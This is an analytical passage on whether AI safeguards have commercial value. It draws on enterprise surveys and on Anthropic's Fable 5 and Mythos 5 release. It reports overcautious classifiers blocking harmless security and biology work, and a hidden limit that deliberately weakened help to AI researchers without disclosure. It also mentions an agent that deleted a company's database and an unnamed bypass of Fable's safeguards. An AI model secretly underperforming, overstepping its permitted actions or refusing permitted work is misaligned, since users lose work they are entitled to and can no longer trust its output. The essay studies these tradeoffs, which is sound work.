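The questions differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison, but worry about privacy and security clearly rises with interest in AI. The same pattern appears within Canada, where information and cultural businesses used AI more than any other industry (42.3%) and were the most likely to call cybersecurity or privacy a barrier (30.9%). Companies seem to discover these risks when they start to use AI or think seriously about it. Premise 1 therefore applies mainly to businesses that want to do more with AI, rather than to the many that want none.

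Some people who answer that AI is "not relevant" to their business might use it if it were more reliable. A builder who sees no use for AI, for example, might change her mind if an agent could price a job as accurately as she can. But surveys cannot show how many such people there are, because someone who has never tried an agent does not know how often it fails.

Counting firms also measures demand poorly, because a two-person café counts as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms in the United States Census Bureau's survey used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment, because the firms using AI were larger than average. In Canada, 30.0% of businesses with at least 100 employees named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier, more than the 21.3% that found AI irrelevant. So Premise 1 is much stronger for large companies than for small ones.

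Spending is even more concentrated. Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and expense software, can see what its customers pay for AI. In October 2026, the top 1% of them spent a median of $10,200 per employee on it, about 625 times the median firm's $16.32. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. Most of these big spenders are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Most of the money currently comes from businesses other than the hospitals that a seller of cautious AI may have in mind.

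### What buyers mean by security

Companies that worry about privacy and security usually worry about their own data. They fear that a seller will keep their prompts, an employee will paste customer records into a chatbot, or a hacker will take over an AI agent. Narrow permissions and good logs help with the last two risks, but training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents doesn't reduce any of the three.

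Monitoring by the seller adds to buyers' worry about stored prompts, the issue in the dispute over data retention for Anthropic's Fable model. A buyer who ticks "security" in a survey could therefore want fewer restrictions of one kind and more of another.

Buyers also judge security by signs that are easy to check. In Deloitte's survey, 77% of companies considered a product's country of origin when choosing a supplier. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 very large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Of these, 65% preferred established suppliers where possible, citing trust, fit with existing systems and ease of purchase. A long relationship with Microsoft may be a sensible reason to trust it, but it doesn't show how well a model's safeguards work.

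Testing the safeguards themselves is much harder, because many companies cannot yet tell whether AI pays off at all. *Survey Says* (Goering, Witte and Elsner, 2026) reports on a survey of 100 senior technology leaders by the investment firm Battery Ventures. In it, 94% said that their organisations lacked a consistent way to evaluate the return on AI, and only 16% saw a positive return on more than half of their AI projects. A company that cannot measure the value of an agent will find it even harder to measure what a particular guardrail adds, which is a serious problem for premise 3.

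### Reasons for changing models

The figures that seem to support premise 3 best come from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic and so gains if people believe that safety sells. Its report *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024) surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies with 50 or more employees. Their most common motive for moving to a new model was "security and safety considerations" (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%).

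A survey of 600 people has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the four motives were close to a tie. The answers also depended heavily on the question. Price was a motive for 44% of companies that moved to a new model, but only 1% mentioned it as a concern when selecting AI applications. Menlo itself attributed Anthropic's growth that year to performance. Anthropic's market share doubled from 12% to 24% as some businesses left GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had become the state of the art.

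By mid-2025, safety had apparently fallen far behind. Heise's *Changing of the guard* reports that in Menlo's next survey, performance led the reasons for switching at 61%, compared with 36% for price and only 22% for security and compliance. The two surveys differ too much to show that buyers had stopped caring about safety within a year.

| | 2024 survey | Mid-2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 600 IT decision-makers | 150 technical decision-makers |
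| Companies | American, 50 or more employees | 5,000 or more employees, plus start-ups with at least $5 million in funding |
| Safety category | Security and safety (46%) | Security and compliance (22%) |
| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Performance | 42%, with capabilities separate at 41% | 61% |

The second survey replaced "safety" with "compliance", which is a different concern. It also reached people building AI products, and engineers are likely to care more about performance than IT managers responsible for preventing data leaks. The rise in performance may also come from the change in categories. In 2024, between 42% and 83% of companies named performance, capabilities or both, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. If the 2025 performance category covered both, its 61% is compatible with no change.

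In the second survey, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that only 11% had changed vendor, or about 16 people in a sample of 150. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same company, and 23% had not changed models. If only those who changed vendor gave reasons, the 22% for security and compliance represents three or four people. If the reasons came from everyone who had upgraded, they are weak evidence about safety. A bank that chose Anthropic for its caution and later moved from one Claude model to the next would give performance as its reason, because the supplier's attitude to safety had hardly changed.

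Some buyers spend little time evaluating a new model before they upgrade. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of the Anthropic users surveyed had moved to Claude Sonnet 4. Few companies can complete a thorough safety review in a month, so these customers either trusted Anthropic to have done one or did not think one was important.

Other surveys suggest that security matters to buyers, but only to a limited extent. In Kong (2025), a survey from a software company, 31% named security and data privacy compliance as their top factor in choosing a model provider. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, found that security and cost had both become more important buying criteria relative to accuracy and reliability. One executive explained that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". This suggests that buyers consider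 safety once several models are good enough for the job. Price also matters more at that point, so a cautious seller would still have to compete with cheaper ones.

### Where the money goes

By November 2026, Menlo Ventures had a simpler explanation of the market: "money follows capability". Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to models rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and might have been expected to credit the company's reputation for safety, so its emphasis on capability is a little more credible than it would be from a rival's investor.

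There is more reason to be suspicious of the figures on which company leads, because each investor found that a company it had invested in was ahead. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, and in January Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending on models. The two findings may both be right, because Wang and colleagues left out start-ups, including the coding companies that spend heavily on Claude, but neither is a neutral measure of the whole market.

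Kharazian's figures come from payments, not survey answers. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Ramp's customers are unusually keen on AI, since 56.8% of them paid for it, whereas 18% of American firms in the Census Bureau's survey used it.

These shares also show that most buyers are not choosing between a safe supplier and an unsafe one. The two companies' shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both companies. That is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. Wang and colleagues found even more overlap among very large companies, 81% of which used or tested models from three or more families. Paying Anthropic for coding and OpenAI for customer service doesn't mean that a company considers either one safer.

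Newcomers can grow quickly in such a market. The share of Ramp's businesses buying from SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October. OpenAI's share meanwhile stayed flat and Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points, so most of SpaceXAI's new customers were adding a supplier rather than leaving one. This is only one month of data, but it fits Menlo's 2025 finding that few companies change vendors.

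Market shares can still move fast when few customers leave, because the market is growing quickly. Menlo estimates that business spending on deployed AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. If a market grows fivefold, a supplier whose share falls from 21% to 9% still more than doubles its sales. Changes in share therefore mostly reflect who wins new work, and much of that work has been coding. Spending on the labs' own coding agents alone rose from $1 billion to $24 billion.

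Restrictions may also keep customers, regardless of their quality, by making it harder to switch models. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that companies had become more reluctant to change models after building their own guardrails and instructions around one. An agent's instructions could run to many pages, and a company that changed models had to test everything again. Such guardrails make a company more likely to stay with the supplier it chose first, whether or not that supplier is cautious.

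### Safety or skill at coding

Daniela Amodei's claim that guardrails drove demand for Anthropic's products is hard to test, because Anthropic also sold what many programmers considered the best coding model. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of the code generation market at 42%, twice OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues later attributed a large part of Anthropic's gains at big companies to coding, even though they excluded coding start-ups. At Ramp's customers, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. One would expect Anthropic to grow this way even if buyers cared only about code.

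The timing of Anthropic's growth also points to coding as the explanation. Anthropic had presented itself as a safety company since it was founded, but it had only 12% of the market Menlo measures in 2023. Menlo dates its rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and says that two later releases strengthened it. Anthropic's reputation for safety stayed much the same, so it cannot by itself explain why sales rose sharply when the models improved. It could still have helped if buyers considered safety only after Claude was good enough to use.

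A better test is where Anthropic does well. It should be strongest in work where a bad answer reaches a customer or breaks a rule if buyers are paying for caution, and among software companies if they are paying for coding. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that its adoption was highest among software companies and start-ups. In their 2026 survey, it led in software development and data analysis, while OpenAI led in general chatbots, internal knowledge and customer support. Air Canada's experience shows why a cautious model should appeal in customer support, so OpenAI's lead there counts against the idea that buyers pay for caution.

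This does not refute the claim, because OpenAI arrived first and many companies adopted chatbots before Claude was a serious competitor. There is also some evidence for the claim in Salesforce's account that finance and health-care customers preferred Claude because it seemed more secure. But this is one supplier's recollection, and spending data would have to show a similar preference across those industries to confirm it.

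Customer support may soon provide more evidence. Among Ramp's customers, the share of assigned AI spending that went to support and related teams rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects companies to use cheaper, faster models for this work. If they instead pay more for models that are less likely to mislead customers, that would be much better evidence for premise 3 than sales to programmers.

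Subtracting the effect of coding from Anthropic's success would not settle the matter either. Training that makes a model follow instructions probably also makes it a better coding agent. If so, some of what programmers spend on Claude is due to safety work, and excluding it would understate the value of safety. But a rival could copy that training without the restrictions.

### The price of a safeguard

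Suppose a company pays $10 more per month for each employee's access to Claude than it would pay for a rival. That premium has at least three parts:

premium = value of better performance + value of better safeguards + cost of switching

The company's payments show only the total. The safeguards could account for all $10 or none of it. Their value could also be negative, if they annoy employees and the better code more than offsets the annoyance. Data from more customers would not help, because each one buys the same combination.

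A choice experiment can separate the parts. Researchers show purchasing managers pairs of imaginary products that vary in price, accuracy and safeguards, and ask which they would buy. Because the researchers vary each feature independently, an accurate product is no more likely to have good safeguards than an inaccurate one. They then estimate a score for each product:

score = a × accuracy + s × safeguard − c × price

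Here a, s and c measure how strongly each feature affects the managers' choices, and the safeguard term is 1 if the product has the safeguard and 0 otherwise. An average manager would pay at most s/c for the safeguard. In an invented example, a full record of an agent's actions adds 0.6 to the score and each extra dollar per employee per month subtracts 0.05, so the record is worth $12 per employee per month. If each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.3, the managers value the record as much as two points of accuracy.

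Such an experiment could also compare restrictions that surveys combine under "security". Managers might pay $12 for a record of an agent's actions, $5 for a guarantee that the seller stores no data, and nothing for refusals to discuss viruses, or even demand a discount for them. These answers would bear directly on premise 3, although managers tend to overstate what they would pay when the money is hypothetical. The researchers also tell them that the safeguard works, whereas a real buyer has to find out whether it does.

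Real purchases avoid both problems, but they show what a safeguard is worth only if it changes while the model stays the same. Anthropic's promise of fewer interventions on biology questions came with new models, so any later rise in sales to laboratories could come from fewer interruptions or from better answers. Comparing sales of a single model offered with and without the safeguards at the same time would isolate their value.

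## One model sold with and without safeguards: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, on the same day and at the same price. Claude Fable 5 had a full set of safeguards and was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had some of them lifted and was for customers Anthropic had vetted. The release is the closest thing yet to a direct test of premise 4, that the gain from restrictions exceeds their cost.

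### What Anthropic sold

In April Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, was too dangerous for general sale. It offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and companies responsible for critical software. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that the group grew from roughly 50 members to 150 by June. On 9 June those members could upgrade to Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards, and everyone else could buy Fable 5. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

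Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it instead and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos.

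A fallback costs the customer less than a refusal, because the customer still gets an answer. If f is the share of tasks that fall back, the average loss per task is

f × (value with the new model − value with the old model)

Suppose a task is worth $87.50 to a customer with Fable and $77.50 with Opus.

| Customer | Share of tasks flagged | Average loss per task with fallback | Average loss per task with refusal |
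|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy firm | 1% | $0.10 | $0.88 |
| Typical customer | 5% | $0.50 | $4.38 |
| Biology laboratory | 90% | $9.00 | $78.75 |

The laboratory loses far less from fallbacks than it would from refusals, but it keeps only $1 of the $10 that Fable adds. If Fable costs more than $1 extra per task, the laboratory should stay with Opus. These figures also depend on Opus doing the work tolerably well. On a task that only Fable can do, falling back to Opus may be worth no more than a refusal.

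The 5% average is also a poor guide to long tasks. If each step had a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, a ten-step session would fall back 1% of the time and a 500-step session 39% of the time. Anthropic says Fable's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, so fallbacks are probably most common on the tasks where Fable's advantage is largest.

Security specialists immediately ran into problems with the safeguards. In *AI Waves 13*, the newsletter writer robotwave relayed complaints from two of them. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said Fable would not even read a blog post related to hacking, and Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code could trigger a downgrade. Because the classifiers scan all of the model's input, including files and search results, a customer could lose access to Fable because of text someone else wrote.

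These safeguards also differ from the permissions and approvals that a buyer sets for its own agents. Anthropic decides what the classifiers cover and how sensitive they are, so customers depend on a control they do not operate, as Forrester points out. The classifiers increase Anthropic's control over the model and slightly reduce the customer's.

Fable briefly had a restriction that customers could not see. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, its technical report on the model, that Fable would deliberately give weaker help to people building advanced language models, without telling them. Ben Thompson quotes the passage in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. But the research platform alphaXiv objected that a researcher whose experiment failed could no longer tell whether the idea, the code or the supplier was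 at fault. A hidden limit can therefore reduce confidence in all requests, even if it affects very few of them. Anthropic soon replaced it with a visible fallback and, in an apology quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called the invisible version "the wrong tradeoff".

### Why equal prices prove little

Most customers could not buy Mythos at any price, so its price reflects what Anthropic chose to charge, not what they would have paid. The equal prices of Fable and Mythos therefore don't show whether the safeguards add to the model's value, reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

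A hypothetical market of four customers shows how misleading sales can be. Two of the customers are security companies, and Anthropic has vetted only one of them. Each version costs $10 per million input tokens.

| Customer | Most it would pay for Fable | Most it would pay for Mythos | What it buys if Anthropic rations Mythos | What it buys if it can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy firm | $15 | $15 | Fable | Either |
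| Bank worried about misuse by its staff | $16 | $14 | Fable | Fable |
| Vetted security company | $8 | $30 | Mythos | Mythos |
| Unvetted security company | $8 | $30 | Neither | Mythos |

With rationing, Fable outsells Mythos by two to one, although only the bank prefers Fable. On average, these customers would pay $11.75 for Fable and $22.25 for Mythos. A different set of customers could value Fable more than Mythos and still produce the same prices and sales.

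Some buyers may have been willing to pay more for Mythos 5, since Anthropic had charged more than twice as much for Mythos Preview and described Mythos 5 as comparable or somewhat stronger. Anthropic has also continued to ration access to Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale in September at the same base price, while Mythos 5.1 stayed limited to vetted partners. Anthropic kept the same division when it released version 5.2 in November.

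The choices of vetted companies would be more informative, since they can buy both versions at the same price. If a bank gave Mythos to its security team but chose Fable for the rest of its staff, that would show that it valued the safeguards for its own protection. If it gave everyone Mythos wherever the terms allowed, it would evidently consider the safeguards worthless or even a drawback.

### Biology: a wide block, then a narrower one

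At launch, Fable fell back to Opus on most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's reason was that useful and dangerous biology overlap, in vaccine research and elsewhere. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on snake venom.

The overlap made the restriction expensive. Anthropic says its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. For a drug company, the difference in value between Fable with and without its biology safeguards could therefore be much larger than the $10 per task in the example above.

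On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Patients could now ask about their laboratory results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. The new classifier was still supposed to catch dangerous and ambiguous requests, so roughly 85% of the original fallbacks must have involved questions that Anthropic later considered safe to answer.

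Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. So in August a clinic got most of the benefit of the new model, while a drug company got almost none.

That difference makes the August update a better natural experiment than the two prices, because the safeguards changed while Fable itself did not. If clinics' spending on Fable rose by 30% after the update and drug companies' spending rose by 10%, the extra 20 points would be a reasonable estimate of what the broader safeguards had cost in sales to clinics. Anthropic could calculate this from its own records. However, the update also sent flagged requests to the newer Opus 5, which may have made the remaining fallbacks less annoying and would complicate the estimate.

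Anthropic offers trusted access for people whose work the classifiers still block. Vetted users get a version with some safeguards removed. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists Fable without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It later introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers professionals several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards.

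With vetting, a customer bears one upfront cost instead of a cost on every request. If applying takes $5,000 worth of a laboratory's time and fallbacks cost it $9 per task, the laboratory recovers the cost of applying after about 560 tasks. A large drug company would reach that number quickly, but a student or a two-person start-up might not, and might not pass the vetting either.

### The suspension

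On 12 June, three days after Fable went on sale, the US government imposed export controls on both versions. It did so after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos returned only for American organisations that the government had approved.

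Anthropic maintained that the bypass was minor. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The cybersecurity safeguards had until then mainly hindered specialists, but the new classifier made them a greater hindrance to programmers, who are Anthropic's most important customers.

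Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would slip through. It called this a safety margin and made it wider than at any previous launch. Because harmful requests are rare, nearly everyone blocked can be an ordinary customer, even when the classifier is quite accurate. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 of them while flagging 2% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 20,000 harmless requests, or roughly 200 for every harmful one it catches.

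The suspension doesn't clearly support either side. Anthropic lost every sale of its best model for nearly three weeks because of a doubtful safeguard, which gives sellers a strong commercial reason to invest in safeguards. But the order applied only to Anthropic's two newest models, not to weaker models that could find the same flaws. Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos may also have made it harder to persuade officials that one bypass did not matter. Thompson asked in Stratechery why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

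The risk remained when Anthropic offered its shares to the public. Its prospectus warned investors that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### The retention rule and the customers it kept away

With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring that prompts and answers be kept for at least 30 days on every platform where it sold models of this class. This changed nothing for consumers, whose data Anthropic already kept, but it overrode existing agreements with businesses that had negotiated zero data retention for these models.

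Anthropic defended the rule by arguing that some attacks can't be seen in any single request. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of espionage campaigns that show up only across many requests. The company promised not to train models on the data, allowed only a few approved employees to read flagged conversations, and logged every time they did so.

These promises did not solve the problem for banks or law firms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a company that let Anthropic store its data would have had to notify its customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial, health-care and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models, and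 that Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff. Anthropic wrote, more mildly, that many businesses "found it difficult to use models with data retention".

Cautious, regulated buyers like these should value a cautious supplier most. Many wanted the model, but a safety measure stopped them from using it. They could still use older Claude models without retention, so Anthropic did not necessarily lose them as customers. But they had less reason to stay if a rival offered a comparable model on better terms.

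Retention was only one of several possible causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, so the revenue lost to it is unknown. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, and each ten percentage points of extra growth would have added about $1.2 billion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the retention problem on page 49 of its October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The passage shows that Anthropic took the problem seriously but not that the loss was large, because companies disclose many risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Almost all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, so it cannot explain the slowdown and, if anything, made third-quarter growth look better.

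Thompson predicted in June that unless Anthropic lost a significant number of customers over the rule, it would eventually start training on the data it had kept. Instead, customers objected and Anthropic changed the arrangement in less than three months.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It lets a customer store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop weapons or the use of a stolen login. They send any alert to the customer, whose own employees investigate it, so Anthropic's employees do not need to read anything.

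Anthropic charges nothing for the service. The customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data and, according to Help Net Security, needs staff to handle the alerts. If a bank spends $150,000 a year on storage and reviewers, and Fable is worth $2 more per task than the older model it would otherwise use, the bank breaks even at 75,000 tasks a year. A large bank can easily have that many tasks for an agent, but a small law firm may not.

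The alerts may also be valuable to customers. Anthropic reports that businesses already monitored their employees and wanted help monitoring agents too. The June rule could also have caught a stolen login early, but a bank had to hand over its data to get that protection. Munish Kumar Sharma, who is responsible for information security at Wells Fargo, called the new design "exactly what we asked for". His praise appeared in Anthropic's own announcement, and Help Net Security cautions that the 100 or more companies consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers.

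The new arrangement still keeps a copy of the data, so it is not zero data retention. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) raised this objection before the launch, when only press reports of the plan were available. The arrangement should satisfy a firm that objected to Anthropic holding its data, but it will not satisfy one whose contracts forbid any copy.

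The service was still new in early December. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that it had entered public beta, meaning customers could use it while testing continued. The 30-day rule remained the default. Anthropic temporarily lets eligible companies use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal work (*Covered Models*). On Amazon's cloud services, this exception runs until 31 December, according to HKU SPACE's copy of an Amazon announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*.

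In June Anthropic considered stored data important enough to override its customers' contracts. In September it exempted eligible customers from storage before the replacement was ready, although its real-time classifiers still checked their requests. Either the risk from these companies was small or the rule's commercial cost was high, and probably both.

### Did the safeguards open the market or shrink it?

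Anthropic says the safeguards made a general release possible, and that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This is believable because it withheld Mythos Preview in April. On this view, Anthropic accepted the fallbacks so that it could sell the 95% of sessions without them early.

How much the safeguards benefit customers depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. Suppose an unrestricted Fable would have been worth $100 million a month to customers, and the safeguards removed 5% of that. Over two months, customers would gain $190 million from the model with safeguards and $200 million from the unrestricted model. The safeguards therefore add $190 million if Anthropic would otherwise have withheld the model, but subtract $10 million if it would otherwise have sold the model unrestricted.

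Critics can fairly say that Anthropic itself chose to hold the unrestricted model back. A less cautious company might have sold it, and Forrester doubted that any leading developer close to a share sale would have kept its best model back indefinitely. But the government suspended sales of the restricted model over one reported bypass, so it would hardly have ignored the same model with no safeguards. Some restriction was probably a condition of selling a model this capable widely in the United States.

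However, if the safeguards let Anthropic release Fable four weeks early, the suspension erased about two-thirds of that head start. In the month before launch, Anthropic had also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem, which is a development tax in Leike's sense.

Evidence that the safeguards drove customers away is strongest for the retention rule, where independent reports describe whole industries that could not use the product. The biology block made Fable useless for some work, but how many sales Anthropic lost as a result is unknown. In both cases Anthropic later reduced the burden on customers while keeping the safeguard, so the original version was more restrictive than it needed to be. Some of the excess restriction came from working quickly, since a precise classifier takes longer to build than a crude one. Speed is a weaker excuse for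 the retention rule, because Anthropic could have asked the banks what they would accept before it overrode their agreements.

Competition may have hastened the change. In August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring the use of its most capable models without keeping customers' prompts and answers, and Anthropic's announcement followed within weeks. The security chiefs of several large banks had already spent months working on Anthropic's design, so it was not simply a response to OpenAI. Still, a bank that refused the June terms in August could point to a competitor with better ones. Both companies kept some monitoring but competed over who would hold the data, and buyers largely got the terms they wanted on that issue.

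## The argument that less restricted sellers win

Premise 5 of the commercial argument is that less restricted rivals cannot take the market. When Anthropic and OpenAI competed over who would hold customers' data, both kept some monitoring, but a less restricted rival could have offered banks a comparable model with none.

The rebuttal is that a less restricted seller does not have to give up anything buyers value. It can copy the training that makes a model follow instructions and offer the same permissions and logs, but leave out the refusals, identity checks and retention rules that slow its customers down. It can then spend the money it saves on a more capable model. Buyers want many of the restrictions they ask for only because models make mistakes, so a more capable model also reduces their need for restrictions.

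### Tools and agents

An early version of this argument concerned AI systems that are not allowed to act at all. Such a system, called a tool AI, only gives information or advice, and a person decides what to do with it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect tools to lose to agents.

The first reason is that people are slow. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person's decisions account for half the delay in a trading system, faster software can at most double the system's speed.

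The faster an agent's software is, the more speed a buyer gives up by requiring a person to approve its actions. Suppose an agent works on a task for 60 minutes and waits five minutes for approval. Skipping the approval would make it 1.08 times as fast. If the software becomes ten times faster, the task takes 11 minutes with the approval and six without, so skipping it makes the agent 1.8 times as fast. If the software becomes 100 times faster, skipping the same five-minute approval makes the agent more than nine times as fast.

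Branwen's best example is chess played with the help of computer programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. From around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. But chess has an exact goal and a lost game harms nobody, so it is weak evidence about work where people disagree over what counts as a good result.

The second reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which other software to use. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database evidently had not. Permissions will lose much of their value if agents do learn this.

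Branwen expected law and the fear of rare disasters to slow the spread of agents without removing the pressure to use them. Companies have since released many agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, attributes this to business sense and user demand. Anthropic sells agents too, so the commercial dispute is now mostly about how tightly to limit them.

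### The case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that buyers want services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. Developers can therefore build services from components with limited jobs, test each component separately and have independent systems check one another's work. These services can include agents with bounded tasks, but Drexler saw no compelling value in an agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals.

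Drexler also disputed the idea that human oversight only slows things down. Finding out what people want is part of designing something for them, so a client who reviews the plans for a bridge is contributing to the design. The need for speed also varies. In missile defence and high-frequency trading, whoever decides too slowly can lose, so competition favours handing control to AI. But a board deciding whether to open a factory has weeks, and an AI system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, so the directors lose little by making the choice themselves.

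Branwen and Drexler therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both expect people to hand over fast decisions, including most of those an invoice agent makes. Drexler's argument for human control applies to slow, important decisions, but a company makes few of those, so they may account for only a small part of its AI spending.

Companies have since built many different services on a few general-purpose models, which looks unlike Drexler's collection of specialised components. But Drexler also pointed out that a system can have a narrow task and broad knowledge. A translation program translates better with broad knowledge of the world. That point supports limiting what a general model may do more than removing knowledge from it.

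Drexler warned that competition for market share could favour systems that please people while harming them. He also thought that somebody would probably build open-ended agents unless others actively prevented it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a related case for tool AI in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argued that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that people can get most of AI's benefits from systems that lack at least one of these. A drug-design program, for instance, can be brilliant at chemistry without being able to run a company. Aguirre proposes legal limits on computing power and stricter liability for systems that combine all three, rather than relying on buyers to prefer more limited tools. This suggests that he expects competition to produce such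 systems without such rules.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can push developers to take risks. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

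The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, and that all the teams choose the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a win is now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

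s = μ/(e × n)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Extra rivals reduce safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous. A higher μ increases safety because differences in ability then matter more than the speed gained by skipping precautions.

What the teams know about their abilities also changes the result. A team that knows only its own ability takes more risks if that ability is low. If every team knows all the teams' abilities, the most able team wins, but its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. The table applies the model's formulas with μ set at 2.

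| Number of teams | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every column here. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own ability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

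AI companies are closer to the last column than the first, because they can test a rival's product as soon as it goes on sale. But the model poorly describes the market for business software. One team wins everything in the model, whereas many businesses buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The model does show how competition can erode safety that has no commercial value. But it has no customers who could pay more for a safer product, so it can't be used to test whether safety has commercial value.

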